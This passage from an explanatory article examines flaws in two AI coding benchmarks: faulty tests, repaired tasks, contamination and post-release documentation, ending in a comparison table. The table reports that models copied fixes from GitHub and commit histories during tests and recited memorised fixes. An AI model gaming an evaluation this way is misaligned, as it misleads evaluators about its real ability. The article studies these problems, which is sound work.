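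The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, solves 99.4 percent of the repaired tasks, and every task is solved by at least one leading system. Dan and colleagues accept that the remaining differences between the top systems aren't meaningful. They also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 percent, but those tasks don't separate the top four systems either. The repairs may slightly favour Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because reviewers used those models' failed attempts to find faulty tasks.

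V2 is still useful for comparing cheaper models or checking that a new version of a coding product hasn't got worse, but it can't track the progress of leading models for much longer. Its makers also can't rule out memorisation, because the public fixes are older than the models they tested. Comparing results on the 858 held-out tasks with those on the original public set could help, with a margin of error of about 4 points at scores around 80 percent. The two sets come from different projects, so the most informative result would be a gap that grew with newer models. Scale Labs says it won't publish held-out results on its public leaderboards.

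### What was knowable at release

Most of the faulty tests were there from the start, and engineers could have found many of them by reading the original pull requests. Others became much easier to find once models could write good solutions that the tests rejected. Dan and colleagues examined failed attempts and found 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of the descriptions, tests and reference solutions had missed. Nobody could have checked the models' training data, their use of GitHub during tests or their eventual near-perfect scores at the start, because those models didn't exist yet.

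A benchmark's documentation therefore needs updating after release. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. For these two benchmarks, such a record would have included most of the last column of the table below.

| Check | Benchmark | What it would have shown at release | What emerged only later |
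|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Verified | Mostly short, clearly described Python tasks, which support a narrower claim | Top scores approached the limit set by faulty tasks |
| Intended use | Pro | Larger tasks in several languages, but with detailed requirements | Leading systems solve almost every repaired task |
| Documentation | Verified | Three reviews per task, published ratings and a warning about contamination | Reviewers had passed at least 82 faulty tasks |
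| Documentation | Pro | Human checks of the setup, descriptions and tests | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and the makers repaired or discarded 480 tasks |
| Provenance | Verified | Public fixes, including one for three issues where the task described one | OpenAI reported the mismatch in 2026 |
| Provenance | Pro | Copyleft projects for the public set, private code for the commercial set | Models copied fixes from GitHub and commit histories |
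| Items and scoring | Verified | Tests that required unstated names or features, if someone had traced or tried them | An estimate that at least 16.4 percent of tasks are faulty |
| Items and scoring | Pro | Descriptions that contradicted the tests, and tests that missed part of the work | An estimate that about 30 percent of public tasks are broken |
| Prior exposure | Verified | Exposure was likely, because the fixes were public | Three models recited some fixes, and disguising the code lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points |
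| Prior exposure | Pro | A legal deterrent to training on the public set, but no proof | Some recall, and no way to rule out memorisation in V2 |
| Real performance | Verified | No comparison with engineers' everyday work | The audits examined the tasks and didn't supply this comparison |
| Real performance | Pro | Lower scores on private code, for unclear reasons | Near-perfect scores on V2, with no matching measure of everyday work |
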